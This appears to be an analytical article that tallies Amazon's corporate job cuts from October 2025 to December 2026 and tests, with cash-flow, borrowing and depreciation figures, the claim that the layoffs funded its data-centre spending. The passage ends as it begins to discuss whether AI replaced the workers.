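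Bloomberg's October 2026 count of about $3 trillion adds up commitments that extend over many years, including leases, whereas the capex forecasts cover a single year. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's accounts list $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. That is more than five times Alphabet's forecast capex for 2026.

Some of those commitments will become capex when the companies take delivery of buildings and servers, but others, such as rent under operating leases, never will. Dividing the $3 trillion total by the number of years would therefore not give annual capex, and adding the total to the 2026 forecasts would count some purchases twice.

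Double counting can also occur between companies. Amazon listed Meta among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter. If Meta has committed to pay for servers that Amazon has yet to buy, the same machines could be counted twice in such a total, as Meta's commitment to Amazon and as Amazon's commitment to its suppliers.

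## How many corporate jobs Amazon has cut since October 2025

Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts in two large rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. It confirmed at least six smaller rounds later in 2026 but gave no number for any of them. Any total must therefore combine Amazon's two rounded figures with estimates from people who spoke to reporters.

| Announced | Jobs cut | Part of Amazon | Source of the number | Amazon's confirmation |
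|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | about 14,000 | Across the company | Amazon | Confirmed, with the number |
| 28 January 2026 | about 16,000 | Across the company | Amazon | Confirmed, with the number |
| 3 March 2026 | at least 100 | Robotics | Two people who spoke to Reuters | Confirmed, no number |
| May 2026 | unknown | Selling Partner Services | None | Confirmed a "relatively small number" |
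| 22 July 2026 | unknown | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) group | None | Confirmed, no number |
| 7 October 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | Mainly Stores | One person who spoke to Reuters | Confirmed a small number |
| 28 October 2026 | no more than 250 | Devices and services | One person who spoke to Reuters | Confirmed a "small number" |
| 1 December 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | One person who spoke to Reuters | Confirmed a "relatively small number" |

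The table probably misses some cuts, because Amazon also eliminates jobs a few at a time without announcing a round.

### The two large rounds

Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced both large rounds in messages to staff. CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* quotes the first message, in which she wrote that Amazon would be "reducing in some areas and hiring in others", with an "overall reduction" of approximately 14,000 corporate roles.

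Read literally, 14,000 is a net figure, meaning the jobs Amazon eliminated minus the jobs it expected to fill elsewhere, so more than 14,000 people may have lost their jobs. In the January message, Amazon (2026) put the reductions at approximately 16,000 roles and mentioned continued hiring separately, so that figure appears to be gross. The familiar total of 30,000 may therefore add a net number to a gross one. Most news reports treated both numbers as counts of layoffs, and Amazon has not published the figures needed to tell how much this matters.

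The January round largely continued the October one. Galetti wrote that many teams had settled their changes in October and that others had not finished until January. The day before the October announcement, Reuters reported that the cuts could eventually reach 30,000, according to GeekWire. The two rounds total 30,000, which suggests that Amazon had cuts of about that size in mind from the start. Together they are the largest corporate reduction in Amazon's history, according to GeekWire, ahead of the 27,000 jobs it cut in 2022 and 2023.

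In January Galetti also told staff that Amazon did not plan to announce "broad reductions every few months". The later rounds with known numbers were all much smaller, but Amazon has since rarely gone more than about two months without confirming another cut.

### The smaller rounds of 2026

The first came in the unit that designs robots for Amazon's warehouses. Amazon confirmed the cuts on 3 March, and two people put the number of white-collar jobs affected at 100 or more (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*). No source has given an upper limit.

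In May, Amazon cut jobs in Selling Partner Services, its division for outside merchants. Outlook Business reported that the company had confirmed the cuts to Business Insider. The division lost more jobs in October, so some of the same teams went through two rounds of cuts in five months.

In the July round, Amazon eliminated roles in "parts of" its AGI group to concentrate on its most important projects, a company spokesman said. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*, could not establish how many. Employees who posted on online forums that day worked under the vice presidents responsible for AGI data services and AGI information. Amazon had already reorganised the group in December 2025, putting it under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president who also oversees chip design and quantum computing. Two of the group's leaders had left by the end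 of February.

On 28 October, three weeks after the Stores cuts and a day before its third-quarter results, Amazon cut jobs in its devices and services unit, which makes Kindle e-readers and the Alexa voice assistant. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amazon cut no more than 250 jobs, mostly in software development, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026).

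The latest round came on 1 December, during the annual AWS customer conference in Las Vegas. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) lists the affected teams as Kindle, books, Amazon Business (which sells to companies and other organisations) and human resources. Amazon told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that the cuts were mostly in retail, e-commerce and human resources (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible because books and Amazon Business are both part of the retail operation.

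State layoff notices reveal some cuts that no one reported as a round of layoffs. Washington's notice rule counts everyone a company lays off in the state within 30 days, even if they worked in unrelated teams. In early July, Amazon disclosed 57 such cuts made in May and early June. A spokesperson told GeekWire that a few businesses had reorganised and that most had cut fewer than five people each. A December 2025 notice covered 84 jobs, which Amazon attributed to "individual business decisions", according to MyNorthwest's *Amazon lays off more Seattle, Bellevue employees amid corporate restructuring*.

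The notices also put a rough upper limit on the unknown number of jobs the AGI group lost in Washington. Amazon told 121 people in the state in July that they would lose their jobs, according to GeekWire's *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* (2026). Of those, 32 worked at a warehouse, which leaves 89 others. If the notice includes everyone Amazon cut in Washington that month, the AGI group lost at most 89 jobs there, though it could have lost more elsewhere.

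### Why the totals differ

Reuters put the December round of job cuts at fewer than 1,000 workers and GeekWire put it at a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). The two figures are consistent, since Reuters gave only an upper limit.

Reports repeatedly treated the upper limit for the Stores cuts as an estimate, and by 28 October Reuters itself was writing "about 1,000". A day later Herrera wrote that Amazon had cut 250 jobs in devices, though the person who spoke to Reuters had said no more than 250. Adding up the later figures gives a higher total than the original reports support.

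A reader can also count the same people twice, because one round can make the news on several dates. Amazon announced the 16,000 cuts on 28 January. The notice covering the 2,198 cuts in Washington became public on 2 February, and GeekWire's later articles call them the February layoffs. The first employees left on 28 April, when TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026) reported that thousands of people were losing their jobs in four states. All three dates relate to the January round. Similarly, the 95 Washington jobs disclosed in November were part of the October Stores cuts.

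Some of the people in the April reports were not corporate employees. Amazon was closing its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go shops at the same time, which eliminated about 400 jobs in Washington. Adding up every Amazon notice would not give the number of corporate cuts, because state notices can cover grocery and warehouse workers as well as office staff. US WARN layoff notices, an online collection of the filings, lists 616 jobs in Homestead and 494 in Port Saint Lucie, both in Florida, without giving occupations.

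Not every announced cut ends in a departure, because Amazon offered most of the US employees affected by the two large rounds 90 days to find another job inside the company. The Washington notice for January states that anyone who secured a transfer before their leaving date would not be laid off, so at most 2,198 people could have left under it. Amazon has not said how many of the 30,000 moved to other jobs in the company.

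### Totals for 2026 and for the whole period

Amazon announced more than 16,000 corporate job cuts in calendar 2026. The three rounds from October to December together add fewer than 2,250. The robotics round adds at least 100, and the scattered cuts in Washington add perhaps another 150, some of which may belong to rounds already in the table. If Selling Partner Services in May and the AGI group in July each lost a few hundred jobs, a reasonable estimate for the year is 17,000 to 19,000.

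Including October 2025 raises the estimate to between 31,000 and 33,000 jobs. A more precise estimate isn't possible, partly because the two large figures are rounded. If Amazon rounded each to the nearest thousand, their sum could be off by as much as 1,000 in either direction, which is more than the number of jobs cut in the October Stores round. "More than 30,000" fairly describes the period since October 2025 but is wrong for 2026 alone. A headline that sets 30,000 job cuts against the 2026 capital budget compares about fourteen months of layoffs with twelve months of spending.

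Counted by departure date, the 2026 total could be well above 19,000, but nobody outside Amazon has the dates needed to calculate it. The 90 days that Amazon offered in October 2025 ran until 26 January 2026, so many people in that round probably left the payroll in 2026. But US employees who received 90 days in the last three rounds of 2026 will mostly leave in 2027.

### A large share of office staff, a small share of all employees

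Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs cut 30,000 jobs in all, or 8.6 per cent of the roughly 350,000 corporate employees it had before the cuts began. Those jobs were equal to 1.9 per cent of its total workforce, which Asianet Newsable reported as 1.58 million people at the end of 2025.

| | Share of 350,000 corporate staff | Share of 1.58 million employees |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (14,000) | 4.0% | 0.9% |
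| January 2026 (16,000) | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both large rounds (30,000) | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| All rounds, upper estimate (33,000) | 9.4% | 2.1% |

Some reports give a slightly higher share. Bensinger's March article puts the 30,000 at nearly 10 per cent of white-collar staff, and Sharecast News (2026) puts it at 10 per cent. Exactly 10 per cent would mean Amazon had only 300,000 corporate employees, so these are probably the same figures rounded up.

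Corporate headcount is the right denominator for judging how hard the cuts fell on office staff. The layoffs did not shrink Amazon's total workforce by much, and the company remained a very large employer.

The layoff notices Amazon filed in Washington state provide a check on its announced total of 30,000 job cuts. The two large rounds eliminated 4,501 jobs there, or 15 per cent of the total. Amazon has roughly 50,000 corporate and technology workers in the Seattle area, about 14 per cent of its corporate staff. These similar shares suggest that the announced total is about right, unless Amazon cut jobs in Washington at a very different rate from elsewhere.

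### Which occupations lost jobs

Washington's notices are also the best evidence of what kinds of work the affected people did, although they cover only about a seventh of the jobs cut in the two large rounds.

| Notice made public | Jobs | Occupations and levels |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 2,303 | More than 600 software engineers; product and program managers, designers, recruiters, human resources staff |
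| December 2025 | 84 | Software development, engineering, recruiting, human resources |
| 2 February 2026 | 2,198 | Software engineers the largest group; engineering managers, program managers, technical product staff |
| Early July 2026 | 57 | 16 software engineers; product managers, creative marketing staff, investigation specialists, risk managers |
| 31 August 2026 | 121 | Software engineers, applied scientists, product managers, technical writers; 32 warehouse jobs |
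| 3 November 2026 | 95 | Software engineers, product managers, retail support staff; some warehouse managers |

Software engineers were the largest group in both big rounds. In October 2025 they held more than a quarter of the jobs cut in Washington state, according to GeekWire's calculation from the filing. This does not establish that engineers were more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs, because the notices list only the jobs cut. Amazon employs many engineers around Seattle, and if they made up a quarter of its staff there, a quarter of the cuts would be a proportionate share.

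Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) reported that the first round of cuts hit engineering and recruiting especially hard. The recruiting cuts stand out more because technology companies usually employ far fewer recruiters than engineers. A company that expects to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters, whatever its reasons for hiring less.

The January round was more concentrated in technical jobs than the October one. More than half of the 2,198 jobs were in Amazon's core product and engineering organisations, according to GeekWire's analysis of the February notice. Legal, tax and advertising sales staff, who appeared in the October list, were largely absent from the January list. The January list also included many people titled "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" in software and product teams, so Amazon was cutting supervisors as well as programmers.

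Most of the Washington jobs cut in that round were in Seattle, which lost more than 1,400, and about 630 were in neighbouring Bellevue, according to Halverson in *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees*. Teams in India, Britain or other American states may have had a different mix of occupations. The October 2026 cuts in particular affected customer service in several countries, and a Washington notice contains little information about those jobs.

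### Hiring during the layoffs

Amazon was recruiting throughout this period. In August 2026, the AWS organisation that builds AI agents, led by vice president Swami Sivasubramanian, wrote to former employees about returning, according to recruitment emails that Business Insider obtained and the Free Press Journal described. The project was called "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative", after the term for an employee who leaves a company and later comes back. The outreach also included non-technical jobs, with a recruiter for the AWS finance team offering one former employee a faster interview process.

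Haley Silva, an Amazon spokeswoman, said that rehiring former staff was an established practice across the company and depended on current vacancies. The reports show that Amazon contacted people, including some it had laid off, but not how many it hired, so it is unclear how much returning engineers would change the totals.

Amazon planned to hire 300,000 workers for the 2026 holiday season, the largest hiring figure of the autumn and ten times the number of corporate jobs cut in the two large rounds. Herrera described this as a regular step to meet peak demand in online shopping. The hiring does not meaningfully offset the corporate cuts, because the work is different and offers little to a software engineer or product manager who has lost a permanent job.

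Amazon's corporate headcount after the cuts and hiring is not publicly known. If everyone in the two large rounds had left and nobody had joined, it would have fallen from 350,000 to 320,000. Hiring would make the true figure higher. Unreplaced resignations, the smaller rounds and any additional October 2025 cuts that a net figure left out would make it lower.

Amazon's published headcount does not show how many corporate jobs it has cut, because the figure combines office and warehouse staff. According to EcommerceBytes, it includes full-time and part-time employees but excludes contractors and temporary personnel. The total rose from 1.546 million to 1.578 million between the second and third quarters of 2025. That increase of 32,000 was larger than the two big rounds of layoffs combined, so ordinary changes in warehouse staffing can easily hide corporate job cuts of that size.

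Local figures don't show how many jobs Amazon has cut either. GeekWire put Amazon's corporate staff in the Seattle region at more than 50,000 in February 2026 and at roughly 50,000 at the end of August. Most of the 2,198 people in the January notice were due to leave between those dates, but the estimates may be too rounded to show a drop of that size.

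## Whether the job cuts pay for the spending

The claim that Amazon's layoffs pay for its data centres assumes that the spending strains Amazon's cash, that the cuts save enough to relieve the strain, and that management made the cuts for that purpose. Amazon could be short of cash and still lay people off for unrelated reasons, or it could cut jobs to fund data centres and save too little to matter.

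The claim that the job cuts pay for the capital spending is worth arguing about only if it means that Amazon would have built less, or struggled to pay, had it kept the staff. In a looser sense, the claim is true of every company that cuts some costs and raises others, because money saved on a recruiter's salary can be spent on servers, warehouse rent, a stake in Anthropic or anything else.

### Amazon is spending more than it generates

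In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. Its net purchases of property and equipment were therefore $210.7 billion. The same calculation for earlier periods, using the results that Amazon (2026) published for the first quarter and its other quarterly releases, gives the path to that point:

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
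|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Operating cash flow rose in every period. Over the year it grew by $37.6 billion, but capital spending grew by $94.8 billion, so free cash flow fell by $57.2 billion. The last quarter accounted for $34.8 billion of that fall.

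The shortfall for calendar 2026 should be similar. If Amazon spends exactly $220 billion, the shortfall would be $52 billion with fourth-quarter operating cash flow unchanged from a year earlier, or $36 billion with growth of 29 per cent, the rate over the latest twelve months.

So the spending does exceed what the business brings in. Whether that counts as strain depends on how easily Amazon can find the rest.

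### Borrowing covered the gap

Amazon ended 2025 with about $123 billion in cash and marketable securities, almost three times the $42.4 billion outflow. It chose to borrow instead, and borrowed more than it ever had before.

| Date | Borrowing | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | US dollar bonds | $15.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | All long-term debt, mainly dollar and euro bonds sold in March | $53.4 billion |
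| June 2026 | Canadian dollar bonds | about $10 billion |
| July 2026 | US dollar bonds | $25 billion |
| September 2026 | Sterling bonds | $5.8 billion |
| Total | | about $109 billion |

The first-quarter figure comes from Amazon's April quarterly report (Amazon, 2026). The dollar part of the March sale raised $37 billion, according to *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* (Transport Topics, 2026). *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the June deal as the largest ever in that currency, and *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026) covers the September deal. The total may be slightly low because, after March, it includes only sales reported in the news.

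Amazon borrowed about $109 billion, more than two and a half times its $42.4 billion shortfall in free cash flow. Much of the difference went into other companies, including $39.8 billion of acquisitions and stakes in the first half of 2026, which free cash flow excludes. Together, the shortfall and those deals come to about $82 billion, which left roughly $27 billion available for repaying older debt, further investments and reserves. In the first quarter Amazon bought $5.6 billion more in marketable securities than it sold or let mature, which would be unusual for a company struggling to fund its servers.

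Demand for Amazon's bonds was weaker in July than in March. IFR, a news service for the debt markets, reported that the dollar and euro bonds sold in March attracted orders worth $158 billion. In July, orders peaked near $62 billion and fell to about $41 billion after the banks trimmed the yield on offer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of extra yield on its longest bonds, and quoted the phrase "investors are pushing back" from a Bank of America note.

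The pushback from bond investors cost Amazon little. An extra 20 basis points on the full $25 billion would have cost $50 million a year. The sale still went through and brought Amazon's borrowing over the previous year to more than $100 billion, according to *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026).

Amazon also borrowed $13 billion in December through convertible notes, which are bonds that the holder can exchange for shares. Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026) gives an initial conversion price of $341.23, about 30 per cent above the share price at the time. Buyers accept interest of only 0.75 per cent, or $97.5 million a year, because they can profit if the shares rise. If every holder converted, Amazon would dilute existing shareholders by issuing about 38 million shares, roughly 0.35 per cent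 of the 10.7 billion on the cover of its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for 2025. Amazon is spending $1.385 billion of the proceeds on capped calls, financial contracts that limit this dilution.

Nobody can trace the borrowed money to particular data centres. Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026) reported that Amazon listed capital expenditures among the possible uses of the December notes, along with acquisitions, working capital and debt repayment. But the amounts and timing are consistent with Amazon borrowing to fund its expansion and investments. It needed outside money for them, and bond buyers supplied more than enough.

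EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) puts Amazon's backlog, the value of services customers have committed to buy and Amazon has yet to deliver, at $578 billion at the end of September, with an average remaining life of 6.1 years. Amazon can collect that money only if its customers stay solvent. One major AWS customer is OpenAI, in which Amazon may invest as much as $50 billion, according to IFR, so some of AWS's revenue may depend on Amazon's own money.

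### What the cuts save

Amazon has not published the payroll saving, so any figure depends on an assumption about what a corporate job costs. Take $250,000 a year, including salary, shares, benefits and payroll taxes. Cutting 1,000 jobs then saves $0.25 billion a year, and cutting 30,000 saves $7.5 billion. Since the true average could be well away from $250,000, it is worth trying other values:

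| Assumed yearly cost per job | Saving from 1,000 jobs | Share of $220 billion | Saving from 30,000 jobs | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.15 billion | 0.07% | $4.5 billion | 2.0% |
| $250,000 | $0.25 billion | 0.11% | $7.5 billion | 3.4% |
| $400,000 | $0.40 billion | 0.18% | $12.0 billion | 5.5% |

The October 2026 cuts in Stores, which set off the headlines, came to fewer than 1,000 jobs. If each job cost Amazon $250,000 a year, cutting 1,000 would save $250 million a year, and it would take more than five years of those savings to pay for the capped calls on the December notes. On any plausible assumption, that round of cuts would pay for a negligible share of the spending on data centres.

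The two large rounds of layoffs save more, but still far too little to pay for the plan. At $250,000 a job, Amazon would have to cut 880,000 corporate jobs to save $220 billion a year. Cutting all of its roughly 350,000 corporate jobs would cover about 40 per cent of that.

Comparing the savings from the job cuts with the full $220 billion may be unfair, because Amazon's business itself pays for all but $42.4 billion of the spending. The $7.5 billion in savings would cover 18 per cent of that shortfall. Covering all of it would require cutting about 170,000 jobs, nearly half the corporate staff.

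The cash saving is smaller than these figures because Amazon pays many of its corporate employees partly in shares, which count as an expense but use no cash. If a fifth of a $250,000 package is stock, cutting the job saves $200,000 in cash. The saving is also smaller if some of the affected employees stayed at Amazon or if it refilled their posts. Amazon was hiring AI and cloud specialists throughout the layoffs, and they are unlikely to be paid less than the people who left.

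Severance reduces the savings further. Amazon took a $1.8 billion charge for planned role eliminations in the third quarter of 2025, according to CRN. It booked another $730 million in the fourth. Together that is about $2.5 billion, or $84,000 for each of the 30,000 jobs. The first charge works out at almost $129,000 for each of the 14,000 job cuts announced that October, and the second at only $46,000 for each of the 16,000 announced in January. The difference suggests that the first charge already covered some of the January cuts.

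At $250,000 a job, the saving repays the $2.5 billion of severance in about four months, so severance hardly affects the long-run saving, though it matters a good deal for 2026. Most of the US employees in the large rounds stayed on the payroll for 90 days after the announcement. If everyone had left on that schedule, in late January for the first round and late April for the second, the 2026 saving would be about $6.0 billion instead of $7.5 billion. If Amazon paid most of the severance in 2026, subtracting the $2.5 billion leaves $3.4 billion, or 1.6 per cent of the year's capital budget.

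### Profit gives a different answer

Supporters of the funding claim could object that the payroll saving should be compared with yearly depreciation, not with the spending itself. Salaries reduce profit in full every year, while the cost of servers is spread over several years. If Amazon buys $100 billion of servers and depreciates them over five years, the charge is $20 billion a year, and a payroll saving of $7.5 billion would offset 38 per cent of it. On this view, management cut jobs to offset a new yearly charge that investors would see in its profits, rather than to raise cash, which it could borrow.

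Amazon's accounts give this objection some support. The company's total depreciation and amortisation rose from about $53 billion in 2024 to about $66 billion in 2025. That total includes some things other than data centres, such as video content and leased assets, but a $7.5 billion saving would still offset more than half of the $13 billion increase.

Amazon does not say how it divides its 2026 budget between equipment and buildings. If half of the $220 billion went on equipment that lasts five years and half on buildings that last 30, the purchases would add about $26 billion a year in depreciation once everything was in use. The payroll saving would offset 29 per cent of that. Amazon expects some of its servers to last six years, which would lower the yearly charge. It does not begin depreciating a building until the building is ready.

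These estimates are sensitive to how long the equipment is assumed to last. Amazon's revision of that assumption added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025, which reduced that year's profit by as much as the pay of 5,600 employees at $250,000 each.

The saving of $7.5 billion a year, or about $1.9 billion a quarter, is also large enough to show in Amazon's reported results. Amazon earned operating income of $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was 13.9 per cent of sales and its highest operating margin ever. Without the saving, the margin would have been about 13.0 per cent. Operating income in the same quarter of 2025 was $17.4 billion, after charges of $1.8 billion for the severance and $2.5 billion for a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (Amazon, 2025). Excluding those charges, operating income rose by $6.4 billion, and the payroll saving could account for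 nearly a third of the rise.

An effect of that size would not be visible in Amazon's net income. In the second quarter of 2026, the company reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, far more than it could save on salaries. Most of that income came from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic.

The saving from the job cuts is trivial beside the cash price of a year's purchases, but it can look substantial beside one year's depreciation on them. If Amazon keeps buying at the same rate, that share will shrink, because each year's servers add a new depreciation charge to the existing ones. With spending of $220 billion a year and the same even split, depreciation on these purchases would reach about $128 billion by the fifth year, while the saving from 30,000 jobs would still be $7.5 billion, or 6 per cent of it. To keep offsetting the same share of depreciation, Amazon would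 have to repeat cuts on the scale of the two large rounds every year.

In the long run, revenue has to cover depreciation, and so far it has. AWS's operating income, which is calculated after depreciation on the servers already running, rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later. The payroll cuts added to Amazon's profit, but AWS's profits were growing strongly anyway.

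The payroll saving would probably also cover the interest on Amazon's new debt. At an assumed rate of 5 per cent, the $109 billion that Amazon borrowed would cost about $5.5 billion a year, compared with a saving of $7.5 billion. That would be a large increase for Amazon, which paid $1.5 billion in interest on its debt in 2025, not counting interest it added to the cost of assets under construction. Comparing the saving with interest is probably the most favourable test of the funding claim, because both recur every year. But the saving would pay only the interest, and Amazon would still have to repay or refinance the debt. Amazon also did not need the saving to pay the interest, because its operating cash flow grew by almost seven times that amount in a year.

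### Why management made the cuts

On the earnings call of 30 October 2025, two days after Amazon announced the first 14,000 job cuts, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and attributed them to the company's culture. Management also said on the call that capital spending would rise again in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

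Jassy's denial is weak evidence by itself. If he had told investors that he was dismissing people to pay for servers, he would have been admitting that money was tight days before Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds. His words "not really" also don't rule out that finance played some part.

Some analysts thought it had. Sky Canaves of the research firm eMarketer told Reuters that October that Amazon was under short-term pressure to offset its long-term investment in AI infrastructure. She was judging from outside the company, but she was describing the profit argument, in which Amazon bears the costs before it sees the returns.

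The timing of the layoffs does not fit a cash emergency well. Amazon recorded the $1.8 billion of severance in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025, so it had probably decided on large cuts by about then, when its free cash flow for the previous twelve months was $14.8 billion. Free cash flow was still positive at the time of the January layoffs. By the time it had fallen to negative $42.4 billion, Amazon was cutting only a few hundred jobs at a time.

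A company that plans ahead would cut jobs before the bills for its spending arrived. Amazon announced the January round of layoffs eight days before it published its $200 billion forecast. Executives must have been working on both during that winter's budget season, and some of the same people would have seen both sets of numbers. It is therefore plausible that the spending plan influenced the layoffs, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

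In July 2026, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year by $20 billion, which equals the yearly pay of 80,000 employees at $250,000 each. It had sold $25 billion of bonds earlier that month, and the layoffs it confirmed were limited to parts of its AGI group. Every round since then with a reported number has been below 1,000 jobs. If payroll cuts were funding the spending, an increase that large should have led to further large layoffs.

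Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon could fund the plan, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He had an interest in saying so, but the bond sales support his claim. It is hard to identify anything Amazon would have had to give up building to keep the 30,000 employees. To keep them, it could have borrowed another $7.5 billion, which is less than it raised in Canadian dollars in June.

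The spending plan may still have given Amazon a narrower reason to cut jobs. Managers who know that depreciation will climb for years have a reason to hold down other costs, even when lenders are willing to fund the spending. That would explain why Amazon cut staff while its profits were rising and before it ran short of cash. But it would be ordinary cost control, which most companies practise whether or not they are building data centres. Amazon has published nothing that ties a headcount target to the capital budget.

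### Oracle and Meta

The link between job cuts and data centres is more explicit at two other companies. Oracle, the database company, has been building data centres for OpenAI and other AI customers. In January 2026 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated Oracle could free $8 billion to $10 billion of cash flow by cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. In March Bloomberg reported that Oracle was planning thousands of job cuts as it dealt with a cash squeeze caused by building data centres.

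The analysts' figures imply a saving of $330,000 to $400,000 per job, towards the top of the range assumed above for Amazon. Oracle expected capital spending of about $50 billion in its financial year to May 2026, so the saving would have covered 16 to 20 per cent of it. Cutting a similar number of jobs at Amazon would cover between 2 and 5.5 per cent of its planned capital spending. Oracle also had a much smaller business to draw cash from and a lower credit rating, so other money was harder to get. The claim that job cuts help fund the spending is therefore believable for Oracle, though the estimate of the saving came from analysts and not from its management.

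Meta, by contrast, has come close to saying that its job cuts help pay for its AI spending. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the company was planning large layoffs, partly to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure. In April Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, told staff that the company would cut about 10 per cent of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, to run more efficiently and to offset other investments. She did not name data centres, but they were by far Meta's largest investment.

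At $250,000 a job, Meta's 8,000 job cuts save $2 billion a year, or 1.4 per cent of the roughly $140 billion it expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. That is a smaller share than Amazon's 3.4 per cent, yet Meta's management told staff that offsetting this spending was a reason for the cuts. Executives evidently can cut jobs with other spending in mind even when the saving pays for very little of it, so we cannot tell what Amazon's managers intended from the size of the saving alone. Unlike Meta's management, Jassy told investors that Amazon's cuts were not really about money.

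## Amazon's reasons for the cuts, and whether AI replaced the workers

Jassy told investors in October 2025 that the job cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Four months earlier, he had told every employee that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. Amazon and its founder have since given other reasons for the cuts, some of which conflict.

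### Amazon's explanations in order

| Date | Who | Main reason given | What they said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy, memo to staff | Efficiency gains (no layoffs announced) | It will reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti, message on the 14,000 cuts | Bureaucracy, layers, moving resources to the "biggest bets" | It makes speed more important, so Amazon must be leaner |
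| 30 October 2025 | Jassy, earnings call | Culture and layers | Not the cause "right now" |
| 28 January 2026 | Galetti, message on the 16,000 cuts | Layers, ownership, bureaucracy | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Bezos, television interview | Overhiring in the pandemic | Nothing reported about its role in the cuts |
| 23 October 2026 | Jassy, podcast | No particular round discussed | Large companies will have fewer people in traditional jobs |
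| December 2026 | Amazon spokesman | Team structure and speed | Nothing in the quoted statement, though one outlet reported a denial |

In the June 2025 memo, Jassy predicted that some existing jobs would require fewer people and other kinds of work would require more, according to EconoTimes. He also told staff that those who became "conversant in AI" would be well placed at the company.

Galetti made a different argument in her October message, which Amazon published. She wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon therefore needed fewer layers to keep up. This argument is about competition, so a company could accept it and remove a layer of managers even if it had no tool that could do their work.

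Jassy made his remark two days later, when Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep headcount roughly flat. Jassy discussed the cuts already announced but did not address future headcount. He blamed years of fast growth, which he said had added layers and weakened the "ownership" of the people doing the actual work. He also said the technological change under way made it important to be lean. His account is close to Galetti's, and both are consistent with the June memo if the savings from AI had yet to come.

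In her January 2026 message, which Amazon published, Galetti no longer gave AI as a reason for the cuts. The closest she came to mentioning it was a phrase about a world "changing faster than ever". This round completed the reorganisation begun in October, so Jassy's "culture" explanation presumably applies to both rounds. His words "not right now" do not apply to any later cuts.

Bezos gave the plainest version of the pandemic explanation. 凤凰网 reported that in the interview he recalled a period of extraordinary pressure, when people stayed at home and ordered heavily, and said that the workforce had grown too large. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Amazon Layoffs* (2026) also reports that he called the repeated cuts necessary for that reason. Bezos was chief executive until July 2021, so he was admitting to a mistake made largely under his own leadership, which makes the explanation more credible.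 He also publicly rejects the idea that AI destroys jobs. According to eWeek's *Jeff Bezos*, he told CNBC that people who warn of mass displacement are "dead wrong" and that coding tools will elevate engineers.

It is unclear whether Amazon itself denied that AI caused the December 2026 layoffs. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reported that the company was stressing that AI had nothing to do with the latest cuts, but it quotes nobody from Amazon saying so. It quotes a spokesman, Brad Glasser, only on team structures and moving fast, which he also discussed with KIRO 7. The article also says Amazon described the December layoffs as part of cuts already announced, but KIRO 7 presents that remark as a comment on the 95 Washington job cuts disclosed in November. The reported denial may be a summary of Amazon's older position. EconoTimes wrote more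 cautiously that Amazon "has not said" AI directly caused the December cuts, which does not mean that Amazon denied it.

### Four meanings of "because of AI"

The claim that Amazon cut jobs because of AI may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

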